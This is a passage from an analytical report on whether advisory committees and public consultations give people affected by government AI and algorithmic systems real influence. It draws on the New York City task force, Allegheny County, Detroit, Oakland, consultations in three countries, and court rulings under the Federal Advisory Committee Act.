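Johnson's other committee got a very different reception. In June 2015 he announced a panel to advise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) on the centres where it detained migrant families. Feinstein and Hemel say its 14 members included doctors, public health experts, law professors and an advocate for immigrants' rights, but mention no parent who had been detained. According to one member, ICE tried to keep certain subjects off the agenda and withheld documents the panel needed. The panel turned to court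 filings, outside organisations and its members' own experience.

In October 2016 the panel called for an end to family detention except in rare cases. Donald Trump won the presidency weeks later, and his administration made family detention an explicit policy. The administration never convened the panel and let its charter expire.

Feinstein and Hemel blame ICE's career staff for thwarting the panel. Staff clearly made the panel's work harder, but the election probably better explains why its main recommendation failed. It is also unclear how much the Obama administration wanted to end family detention, since it had opened new centres in 2014 and been slow to obey a court order to release children.

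Both committees advised the same department under the same secretary. The aviation committee advised officials on how to do something they wanted to do, and many of its members represented the airports and airlines that would have to help. The detention panel advised officials to give up a policy. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the theory that advisers have more influence over how a system works than over whether it exists.

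### Whether state AI committees lead to consumer protection

There are hardly any statistics on how often agencies follow AI committees' advice. Migineishvili and colleagues mistakenly credit *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) with an encouraging finding that links AI committees to consumer protection laws. The study did not test for such a link.

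Parinandi and colleagues examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and how legislators voted on some of them. They found that legislators who sat on a committee with jurisdiction over a consumer protection bill were more likely to vote for it, which is unsurprising because they may have helped shape it. This finding concerns the legislature's own committees and is not evidence about advisory committees.

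The study shows why a simple comparison of states would be misleading. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, although the evidence was weak. On consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8 per cent for a Democrat and 84 per cent for a Republican. Party control could therefore have led to both the committees and the laws. High unemployment and inflation made states less likely to adopt AI laws, and might also discourage them from setting up committees. Some AI bills did little more than create a study committee, so a count of AI laws can include the committees whose effect a researcher wants to measure.

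AI committees could still lead to better laws. To find out, researchers would need to compare states before and after their committees reported, alongside similar states that had no committee. Migineishvili and colleagues had reports from only 18 states, so any estimate would be imprecise. Comparing the text of the bills with the reports might reveal more. If a committee proposed that landlords must tell applicants when software has rejected them, and the proposal then appeared in a bill for the first time, in similar words, that would be reasonable evidence that the committee had influenced the bill. It would not by itself show that tenants had influenced the committee.

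## Case reports: what happened to affected people's input on AI

A case report can trace one objection from the person who raised it to the official who did or didn't act on it, whereas agreement rates show only whether officials and advisers reached the same position. New York City's record is unusually full because both the city and its critics published accounts of the same AI task force.

### How a disclosure bill became a task force

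In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test the systems. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about what such systems decided. At a hearing in October, most speakers from the public supported the bill. City officials doubted that it was workable and warned that disclosure could create security risks or help people game the systems.

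*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a "shadow report" by a coalition of critics, traces what happened next. One later draft required the mayor to publish a list of every system and its purpose. The version the council passed in December, by 47 votes to none, dropped all the disclosure requirements and kept only a task force to study the subject, although most speakers at the hearing had supported disclosure. This may still have been the best deal available to Vacca, who was in his last term.

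Local Law 49 gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six matters:

- which systems the rules should cover
- how people could get an explanation of a decision about them
- how to find out whether a system hit protected groups harder than others
- what to do for people harmed in that way
- what to tell the public about each system
- whether the city could archive its systems

The mayor appointed the members, who had to include experts in fairness and people from charities representing New Yorkers affected by the systems. The law did not reserve seats for affected people themselves. It also did not require the city to follow the members' advice, or to release information that was proprietary or could compromise police work or public safety.

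The final report names 20 people. Nine were city officials, including all three co-chairs. Of the other 11, seven came from universities and research institutes, three from advocacy groups and one from a technology industry association. Khalil Cumberbatch, who worked for a criminal justice reform coalition, had spent five months in immigration detention before a pardon prevented his deportation. He probably had the most direct personal experience of being harmed by government decisions. Judged by membership alone, the committee was better for affected people than most of the federal AI bodies, because most members came from outside city government and only one was an industry lobbyist.

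### A definition nobody could agree on

The law defined an automated decision system as any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted in its official report that this could include a spreadsheet a clerk uses to add up a column. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it covered every harmful system. Others thought a rule covering every spreadsheet would be impossible to carry out and would distract the city from the systems that mattered.

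The members took up the question in the summer of 2018, still had no answer in April 2019, and never agreed on one. The final report instead proposes ranking systems by their complexity, their use of personal information, their effects on people's liberty or finances, and similar criteria, so that agencies can start with the most important ones.

The critics proposed a reasonable solution to the spreadsheet problem, combining a broad definition with a public record of what each agency had left out and why, and a procedure for challenging the omissions. An agency could then exclude a trivial Excel formula with one line in the record. The coalition had sent the task force a definition in August 2018, along with a list of more than 127 experts and organisations to consult. According to Richardson, the chairs thanked the coalition and did not follow up.

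### The missing list of systems

The members had no examples to look at, which made it hard to define the category. In April 2019, 11 months after the mayor named the task force, its chair told the city council that the city did not plan to give either the task force or the public a list of its systems. The chairs also admitted that the members had not reviewed any system in use in New York. Outside members had repeatedly asked to see some, and one told the council that the task force could not do its job without them. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published its own list, pieced together from press reports and public documents.

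In the official report, the city's defence is partly that officials could not list the systems until they knew what counted as one. They also had to check whether showing a system to outsiders would breach privacy, security or a vendor's trade secrets. After setting up a legal review, they showed the members four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

The city could have listed the systems' names and purposes without revealing any code or personal data, though these difficulties were real and the law allowed it to withhold some information. The child welfare and social services departments both had officials on the task force, yet neither supplied an example. The members therefore made recommendations about systems that affect investigated families and benefit claimants without, so far as the report shows, reviewing one from either department.

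### Public meetings in the last few months

The task force had no website until November 2018, and the site did not name all the members until February 2019. The first public forum was on 30 April 2019, less than seven months before the final report. The first two hours went to invited experts and the third to the public. When people used their hour to question the task force about its secrecy, some outside members answered candidly, and the chairs ended the session half an hour early. At a second forum in May, 12 members of the public spoke.

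The official report also counts six smaller community sessions across the five boroughs. Richardson objects that the task force's website never advertised the summer meetings in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx. The Queens meeting drew few people.

The task force reported that the communities it most wanted to hear from often had more urgent concerns, and that people had more to contribute when the conversation was about a policy area they knew. This is plausible, since many parents have opinions about how the city assigns school places but few people have opinions about "automated decision systems". The missing list therefore hampered the public as well as the members, because both had little to react to.

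Two tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn complained at the May forum that their landlord wanted to install face recognition at the entrance to their homes. A task force co-chair and another member met the tenants' association in June. The task force mentioned the meeting in its final report and explained that private companies' systems were outside its remit. That was correct, since the law covered only city agencies, but the tenants got no recommendation. Their association later endorsed the shadow report.

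### The official report and the shadow report

The task force collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, advocates, experts and its own members, and kept those its members could agree on. The report, published on 19 November 2019, recommended a central office to guide agencies, public education about the systems, published information about the most important ones and an internal process for detecting discrimination. It also recommended that agencies consult affected communities while developing or buying a system, but only "where not contrary to the need for the efficient operation of government".

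Some members wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, but others objected, so the report left those powers out. Outsiders outnumbered the other members 11 to nine, but their majority gave them much less influence because the task force worked by consensus, which allowed the nine to block proposals. The task force defended its general wording by arguing that too much detail would convey false certainty about a new field.

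The coalition wrote its shadow report before the official one appeared, so it contains alternative proposals rather than a review of the official report. These proposals are far more specific than those in the official report. For instance, people refused public benefits would get an explanation within five business days. Agencies would consult affected people several times before buying or building a system. If a system harmed a protected group, the agency would have to stop using it or, where stopping would do more harm, redesign it with members of that group.

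Richardson's account of the process is not neutral. The AI Now Institute published it, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-directed the institute, sat on the task force, so the critics had both inside knowledge and a grievance. But the city's own report confirms the main facts: the members never settled on a definition and saw only four systems.

### What later city rules took from them

On the day the report came out, the mayor acted on one recommendation by creating the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, a modest version of the central office. A week later Peter Koo, who had chaired the council's technology committee earlier that year, introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their systems every year. New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022), with Koo as its first-named sponsor, imposed that requirement.

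The city now publishes the kind of list that its officials declined to produce in 2019. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies for 2022. Some of that growth may reflect fuller reporting rather than greater use.

The task force deserves only limited credit for the list, because a draft of Vacca's bill included it before the task force existed. The order of events fits two readings. Replacing the disclosure rules with the task force may have delayed publication by several years, or the task force's public failure to get a list may have persuaded the council to require one.

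In November 2025 the council unanimously passed a package of three bills called the GUARD Act. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) called it at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms. The act creates an office that will "audit, monitor, and regulate" agencies' AI tools (New York City Council, 2025) and investigate complaints from the public. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a summary of the main bill, the office will also assess the risks of tools before agencies use them and let people comment on particular tools. The office looks like the central one in the official report, with some of the authority that the dissatisfied members had wanted.

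It did not satisfy all the critics. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which had endorsed the shadow report, testified against earlier drafts of the three bills because they lacked clear requirements and covered too little (Schwarz, 2024). The city has also been slow to carry out the law. In July, McDonough (2026) reported in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that the new office was overdue. In August, according to Smart Cities Dive, state auditors found that the city's technology office had only partly carried out three recommendations from 2023 and had still not finished its requirements for approving AI tools.

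### Allegheny County: a community of professionals

In New York, the public became involved late. In Allegheny County, whose family screening tool scores reports of child maltreatment, officials held meetings early on, but mostly with people who worked in the system.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined the county's records as part of a study of 22 documents about three uses of AI or surveillance technology by local government. Eight documents concern Allegheny, seven concern facial recognition in Detroit and seven concern surveillance rules in Oakland. The method, critical discourse analysis, treats official wording as evidence of who holds power. For each document the researchers recorded:

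- whether community members appear in their own words
- what terms officials use for their contributions
- how officials justify the decision
- where in the document the community's views appear
- which claims made elsewhere are missing

Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion. They did not publish a measure of how often they had agreed.

They argue that agencies fall into a "legibility trap". An agency can easily record how many people attended a meeting or whether they worried about data security. But it has no category for the view that the system should not exist, so that objection goes unrecorded even if nobody intends to suppress it.

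The county says community engagement was "a priority for the County throughout the project". It held six meetings about the tool, including three early ones to get feedback from outside stakeholders. It also commissioned an ethical review, an evaluation of how staff used the tool and another of its effects, and published the results. Officials described this work as a model of responsible AI governance, and it is more than New York did for any single system.

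The stakeholders named in the county's evaluation were department staff, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. At the community meetings, presenters explained that the tool would use only data the county already held. That addresses privacy, but not the objection of a parent who thinks the county is treating her poverty as a sign that she will mistreat her child.

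Pandey and Saxena could not find that objection in any official document, whether accepted or rejected. The ethical review covered whether the county should use the most accurate instrument available, and concluded that this would be hard to argue against. It did not cover whether signs of poverty should count towards a family's score at all. The researchers conclude that the county's process had filtered out the objection before participation began.

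The documents are good evidence that the county did not treat the objection as input, but weaker evidence that nobody raised it. A parent could have spoken at a meeting without the minutes or the evaluation mentioning it. The researchers also meant to include one community-written document for each case, but the eight listed for Allegheny all appear to come from the county or people working for it. They took the families' objections from a 2019 academic study. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also the lead author of the report on how the tool was developed. So at least one person close to the tool heard what families thought of such systems, although the county had been using its tool since 2016.

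The staff who use the tool had influence that the families lacked. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in how often reports led to an investigation. Hotline workers reduced the disparity to 9 per cent by using their own judgement. They could depart from the score on every call, so they did not need a committee to do this.

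### Detroit and Oakland

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spent the next three years organising against it. In September 2020 Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on its Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. One member, James Tate, explained that victims of crime wanted the police to have every possible tool.

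Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a mere preference, which it could then outweigh with another preference. This seems a little unfair to Tate, who gave a reason and whose constituents also included crime victims. The researchers also relied on a local radio station's news report for their account of the debate, so they cannot rule out that members answered Petty in remarks the station did not broadcast.

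In 2021, after years of campaigning by opponents, the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy any new surveillance technology. The ordinance exempts emergencies, which the police define, and Petty expected them to use the exemption repeatedly. The opponents had not stopped the system they objected to, but they had changed how later ones would be approved. By then Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider such exhaustion a harm in itself, caused by officials who keep asking for testimony without responding to it.

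Oakland has the strongest rules of the three. The city must submit surveillance technology to its Privacy Advisory Commission for review before acquiring it. The commission is advisory, but the city council must consider its recommendation and may approve a purchase only if the council finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The city must also report every year on the technology it uses.

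Even so, the nine volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena identify a real difference between Oakland's legal wording and Allegheny's, but they do not trace any specific purchase that the commission stopped or altered. Their evidence is therefore better on how much power the commission has than on what it has achieved with it.

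### What became of the national committee's advice

The federal government has adopted some of the advice of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee recommended putting someone in charge of AI at every federal agency and creating a national research resource to give academics access to computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI that October called for chief AI officers at agencies and a pilot of the research resource.

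The government adopted these recommendations, but the committee's influence is doubtful. A separate federal task force had published a detailed plan for the research resource four months before NAIAC's report. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the chief AI officers, so officials of both parties evidently had their own reasons for wanting them.

Also in January 2025, the committee voted on ten priority areas for the incoming administration. Almost any AI policy will overlap with a list that long, so only a reply from the government could establish which areas it adopted and which it dropped. FACA requires the President to respond to a committee's public report, and this duty probably applies here because the law makes NAIAC an adviser to the President.

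None of this shows that affected people had influence. They had no seats of their own, so they had to rely on public comments or on members who spoke for them. The 2023 report recommended more resources to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved. That recommendation would probably have helped them most, but a civil rights lawyer could have proposed it without hearing from any claimants.

### Open consultations in three countries

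Governments can also invite everyone to comment, without a committee. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Colombia asked about a roadmap for the ethical adoption of AI, and Australia asked about responsible AI in general.

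| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | 5 weeks, 2024 | 9 days, 2024 | 9 weeks, 2023 |
| Written responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 public |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 58% | Individuals, 36% |
| Companies | 9% | 25%, with the rest of the private sector | 24% |
| Charities and civil society | 5% | 4% | 14% |

Aaronson and Moreno listed everyone who responded and sorted them by how they described themselves. They then looked at how each government publicised the consultation, what background information it provided and whether it could show that it had used the comments. Finally, they placed each country on a standard scale of public participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide.

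The researchers concluded that all three governments had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but that none had been responsive. None had made a sustained effort to reach people who don't already follow policy. The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Only one of the 73 responses was classed as coming from an individual.

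Colombia also offers the clearest sign that a consultation was a formality. The ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. That was enough time to read the 73 responses, but left little time to rethink a national plan. When the researchers wrote to ask, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions, but it did not point to a particular change.

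Aaronson and Moreno put Australia on the same level as Colombia, which seems too harsh given the evidence they describe. Besides taking written submissions, the Australian government heard from 345 people at an online town hall and about 200 at roundtables. Its interim response in January 2024 matched public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. It took up suggestions from Salesforce and the insurance industry's association, but also from an anonymous individual. The consultation overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated methods to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

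A more general weakness of the study is that it measures whether governments showed that they had listened, not whether the comments changed anything. The researchers did not check the request in each comment against the policy. In the US case, they found that anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the NTIA's July 2024 report advised against restricting such models for the time being. Those commenters got much of what they wanted, but the agency never explained whether their comments influenced its advice.

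We also don't know how many of the commenters were affected people, because the category "individuals" includes both artists whose work trained a model and engineers who build models.

### Whose comments change federal rules

Research on ordinary US regulations has come closer to measuring influence, because agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and then publish a final one. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters had asked for with how the final rules differed from the proposals. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other commenters.

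Businesses may win because agencies fear them, or because their lawyers and engineers send in detail that officials can use. The result for a benefit claimant is much the same either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the detail matters most, a legal aid group could help her by turning her experience into a specific amendment. Sending large numbers of comments seems to be a poor substitute. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency and found the agency generally less responsive to them than to more substantive comments.

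These studies did not cover AI, and the older one dealt mostly with rules that attracted little public attention. Also, an agency issuing a formal rule must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court, but the NTIA was writing a report and did not face that risk. If businesses have an advantage even when agencies must respond to comments, people without lobbyists probably do no better when agencies don't have to respond.

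### When officials asked, what they shared and who answered

| Case | When people could give input | What they could see | What answer they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | With the systems already in use, and late in the task force's term | Four systems for members; no official list for the public | A general report that the city did not have to follow |
| Allegheny | Partly before launch, but mainly professionals | An explanation of the data used | Published reviews that did not address the main objection |
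| Detroit | After the police had signed the contract | A system already in operation | A council vote against them, then a new ordinance |
| Oakland | Before each purchase | Police documents, some allegedly withheld | A council decision that must take the commission's advice into account |
| United States | Before the NTIA wrote its report | Background and 52 sub-questions | A report that did not trace the effect of comments |
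| Colombia | After the ministry had a full draft | A draft that was hard to find | A statement that comments had improved the roadmap |
| Australia | Before the government chose its measures | A discussion paper | A response linking concerns to measures |

Early input is more useful than late input, since an agency that has signed a contract must pay to change its plans. But Allegheny held early meetings and still missed the main objection because it invited the wrong people. Access to information mattered in nearly every case, and even Oakland's commission, which had legal backing, had trouble getting documents. Oakland is the only case here in which the law clearly required the decision-maker to consider the advice before acting. In the other cases, officials could choose how much to explain, and only those in Australia explained much.

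Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several tend to occur together. A city willing to give a commission legal standing is probably also more willing to listen to it. The cases are not typical, because researchers and campaigners tend to write about consultations that went wrong or caused a fight rather than committees that quietly persuaded an agency to fix its software. The true record may be somewhat better than these reports suggest.

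Critics' reports can disprove a general claim. The New York case shows that a committee with a majority of outsiders can still lack the information it needs, and the Allegheny case shows that an agency can hold six meetings about a tool without recording the view of anyone the tool scores. Such findings are most reliable on dates, names and documents, which anyone can check, and least reliable on motives. Richardson's timeline establishes that New York's officials did not produce a list, but it does not establish whether they were hiding something or, as they maintained, did not know what belonged on it.

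## The legal record: balance, openness and survival

New York's critics could only publish their own report. People shut out of a federal committee can also sue, because judges may enforce the duties FACA puts on officials. Plaintiffs have done fairly well when demanding records and open meetings, but less well when challenging a committee's membership. None of the rulings below required an agency to follow a committee's advice or revived a committee that officials had closed.

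### Why judges avoided the balance requirement

In the 1980s the Agriculture Department set up a committee on harmful microbes in food. Of its 18 members, six worked in the food industry, six for federal agencies and two for research firms. The rest were two academics and two state officials. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued because the committee had no consumer representative with public health expertise.

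The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the dismissal of the suit in 1989, but its three judges disagreed about whether Public Citizen should lose and why. *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters 2012) reviews their opinions. Judge Silberman thought FACA gave courts no standard to apply. He argued that a "consumer representative" usually means someone who wants more regulation, but that opponents of regulation also have a theory of what is good for consumers, so a judge who chose between them would be making a political decision.

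Judge Friedman left the choice largely to the official who appoints the members, and seemed willing to step in only if industry alone were represented. Judge Edwards, who dissented in part, thought courts could review balance even though the statute was vague. Two of the three judges thus left some room for claims about balance, but Walters found that trial judges in Washington mostly followed Silberman.

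Silberman had a point, because a judge asked to seat "affected families" on a panel about Allegheny County's screening tool would have to choose among families who want different things. But the judge could still tell if the panel had no affected families at all, even without knowing the ideal mix.

Other appeals courts have split on the question.

| Appeals court | Committee | Who sued | Can judges enforce balance? |
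|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, 1999 | Scientists advising on diesel exhaust in mines | A group worried about overly strict limits | Yes, but agencies have considerable discretion |
| Tenth Circuit, 2004 | Three councils on public land | An environmental coalition | Yes, at least where regulations list the groups to include |
| Ninth Circuit, 2008 | Industry advisers on trade | A public health policy group | No, unless a more specific law or rule sets a standard |
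| First Circuit, 2020 | Environmental Protection Agency committees | Scientists | Yes, though many different balances can be fair |

A detailed rule about membership generally helps plaintiffs, but not always. In 1994 a trial judge in Washington refused to review the balance of a committee whose statute called for at least one attorney, one ethicist, one practising physician and one theologian.

Walters blames the confusion on these courts' shared assumption that balance means counting delegates. Walters would have judges ask whether the committee's record covers all the relevant viewpoints, which is closer to how they review an agency's reasons for a rule. Tenants could then win a case if the committee had ignored their evidence, even if they had no right to a seat. But an agency might satisfy this test by listening to one tenant for ten minutes and summarising her remarks in an appendix.

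### Two rulings from 2020

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the National Security Commission on AI in 2019 after the commission met in private and refused to release its records. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020, McFadden decided that it could be both, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and records also applied.

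The commission began holding public meetings that summer and published its final report in March 2021. Outsiders could therefore follow roughly the last third of its work, but they could not change its membership, and the members from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept their seats.

The other case was about membership. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr appointed a presidential commission on law enforcement whose members all came from law enforcement. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, objected that a body studying policing, including relations between police and the public, had nobody from civil rights groups, criminal defence or the communities concerned. Judge John Bates ruled in October 2020 that the commission was not fairly balanced and had broken the rules on openness. Bates sat on the federal trial court in Washington, where judges had usually declined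 to consider balance.

Bates's ruling remains the most useful one for affected people, because he treated the absence of outside perspectives as a defect in a committee full of experienced professionals. Its practical effect was modest, since the commission published its report that December with a court-ordered notice about the violation and did not have to start again with new members.

### The Climate Working Group

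In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright convened the small Climate Working Group to write a report on climate science. The EPA then used the report in its case for repealing the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases harm people's health. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that Wright had picked climate sceptics in secret and that FACA required openness and balance.

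The government relied on an exception for groups that meet only to exchange facts or information, but Judge William Young rejected that defence in September 2025. According to *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* (2025), a press release from the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs, Young wrote that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry", since it clearly offered advice on climate policy. Two weeks earlier, the government had told the court that Wright had disbanded the group and argued that the case was therefore moot. Young let the case continue but denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction.

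In January 2026 Young ordered the Energy Department to release some records it had withheld, and the names of federal employees who had reviewed the report. On 30 January he declared that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). According to the docket summary in Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young was satisfied that releasing the records had remedied the secrecy. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken FACA.

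The report still stood. As of May 2026, the database listed no order to withdraw it or stop using it, and no appeal. The plaintiffs gained documents that they could use against the EPA in other proceedings, which may prove valuable. But the group had finished its work and dissolved before any judge ruled, and an official who wants a friendly report quickly might consider a later declaration a minor drawback.

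Judges can go further and bar an agency from relying on the work of a committee that violated FACA, as a court in Montana did to the Interior Department in 2019. Such an order removes the benefit of breaking the law, but it still doesn't add the missing people to the committee.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and when. The CDC decides whether to adopt the advice, but the recommendations have unusual legal weight. For example, private insurers must cover the recommended vaccines at no charge, and a programme for low-income children buys vaccines from the committee's list.

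On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he announced the first replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics, other medical organisations and several patients sued. On 16 March 2026 the judge granted much of what they wanted, in a preliminary ruling that they were likely to win (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

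Murphy avoided Silberman's problem by using the government's own documents as the standard. The committee's charter calls for members with expertise in vaccines, immunisation or closely related public health work, and its "membership balance plan" lists the specialties to consider. He compared both documents with the public biographies of the 15 members.

Nine members fell short: six had no evident vaccine expertise, including a transplant surgeon with more than 120 publications, and three had some relevant experience but not enough. The other six were counted as having meaningful experience of vaccines. The true number may have been lower, because Murphy assumed that the two newest members, whom Kennedy had appointed after the plaintiffs filed their motion, were qualified.

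How Kennedy chose the members also counted against him. Selection had historically taken about two years and included appeals to about 30 partner organisations. This time it took less than four months, even on a generous estimate, and there was no notice in the *Federal Register*. The government gave no reason for the change.

Murphy suspended the appointments of all 13 members the plaintiffs had challenged, including four he had not found unqualified. He thought the whole selection was tainted, and that picking out individuals would amount to choosing the committee himself. He also suspended the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. He did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed.

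Another part of the ruling did more for the committee's influence. In January 2026 the CDC had cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. Murphy suspended the cut because Congress had named the committee in several laws about health benefits, and those laws would make no sense if the CDC could act without it. He concluded that the CDC must "at least" consider the committee's recommendations, but did not decide whether it may then reject them. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* explains that this decision, together with the suspended votes, restored the schedule of June 2024.

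That is as close as these rulings come to giving advice legal force, and it depends entirely on statutes that name this committee. Congress attached no such consequences to the advice of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, so Murphy's reasoning would probably not stop an agency from changing its AI rules without consulting that committee.

### The appeal, and a trap for weak committees

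The government appealed on 29 April, according to the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Notice of Appeal* (2026). It challenged only the suspension of the 13 appointments, so the old vaccine schedule stays in place for now, whoever wins the appeal.

Its lawyers made three main arguments in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026). They argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the membership, because any harm came from the CDC director's later decision to adopt the advice. They also argued that courts can review only final agency actions, and that appointing an adviser is not one. Finally, they argued that Murphy's remedy was too broad, since he could have suspended only as many members as it took to restore balance.

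If the First Circuit accepts the first two arguments, a committee's lack of power will protect it from lawsuits. The vaccine committee's recommendations at least affect insurance coverage once the CDC adopts them. Most AI committees write reports that have no automatic effect, so a tenant left off such a committee would find it even harder to show that its makeup had harmed her.

The plaintiffs could not rely on the argument that the committee was powerful. FACA covers advisory bodies, so they had told Murphy that this one was still "primarily advisory", and the government quoted that statement against them. To challenge a committee's membership under FACA, plaintiffs have to show that a primarily advisory body matters enough for its membership to harm someone.

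At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals judges focused on the remedy. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that Chief Judge David Barron found it "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one judge could not tell what authority the order was based on. These comments suggest that the court may narrow the order, but judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict their ruling. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

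In the meantime the committee has only two active members, too few for a quorum, and by October it had cancelled two meetings. Woodward and Zorn warned that nobody could add a newly licensed vaccine to the schedule, which would affect patients who need insurance to pay for it. Kennedy could appoint qualified people, since Murphy expressly declined to stop him from rebuilding the committee. The government replied that the courts might block new appointees as well.

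### What balance among experts leaves for everyone else

Murphy's ruling helps people who want competent advisers more than it helps people who want a seat because a policy affects them. He wrote that a committee of non-experts cannot represent balanced views "within the relevant scientific community", so for this committee he measured balance among qualified people. A committee of fifteen eminent immunologists and no parents would probably have passed, although the balance plan mentioned "consumer issues" as one specialty to consider.

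The reasoning could even be used against affected people. Suppose the housing department created a technical committee on the accuracy of tenant-screening software and gave three seats to tenants rejected by such software. A vendor could quote Murphy and argue that these tenants lacked the expertise the committee's work required.

The tenants could answer that Murphy tied balance to each committee's function, so their experience would count for more if the charter also covered what happens to people after a rejection. The current federal regulation also helps them a little, because under it agencies should consider groups "potentially affected" by a committee's advice, and qualifications can be "professional or personal". But the words "should" and "as appropriate" leave agencies discretion, and the agency writes the charter. Bates had an easier case in 2020 because the subject of Barr's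 commission was so broad that police experience alone plainly did not cover it.

Affected people may find it easier to get into court than to win there. Murphy accepted that FACA's balance rule protects people "directly affected" by a committee's work, and that the patients had a direct interest. But he justified urgent relief by citing doctors' unpaid time and medical organisations' extra costs, and he doubted that the patients' anxiety was enough. A tenants' union with a payroll could show such costs more easily than a tenant.

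Future plaintiffs will also have less to base a case on. Until 16 December 2025, when GSA's deregulatory rule took effect, an agency had to write a balance plan when it set up or renewed a committee. The vaccine committee still had its old plan, and Murphy relied heavily on it. An agency that creates an AI committee today can decline to write one, which leaves a judge with little more than the phrase "fairly balanced" to apply.

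### Ways around FACA

Even a strict balance rule would apply only to groups that FACA covers. The housing department could get all the advice it wanted from software vendors without creating such a group.

- **Officials only.** Like the White House with its AI task force, the department could rely on federal employees and invite vendors to attend. The vote-or-veto test for such guests comes from a 2005 D.C. Circuit ruling on Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.
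- **A contractor.** The department could pay a consulting firm to assemble a panel and report back. The same court held in 1999 that FACA did not cover a panel of experts that a contractor had selected and run for the EPA.
- **A subcommittee.** The open-meeting rules do not reach these groups, which can do much of the work. At the vaccine committee, they draft the recommendations on which the full committee votes. In 2025 Kennedy removed representatives of outside medical organisations from those groups, calling them special interests.
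- **Separate conversations.** Officials can meet vendors one at a time, or hold a single meeting at which each vendor gives its own opinion. FACA covers advice from a group as a group, so neither meeting counts.

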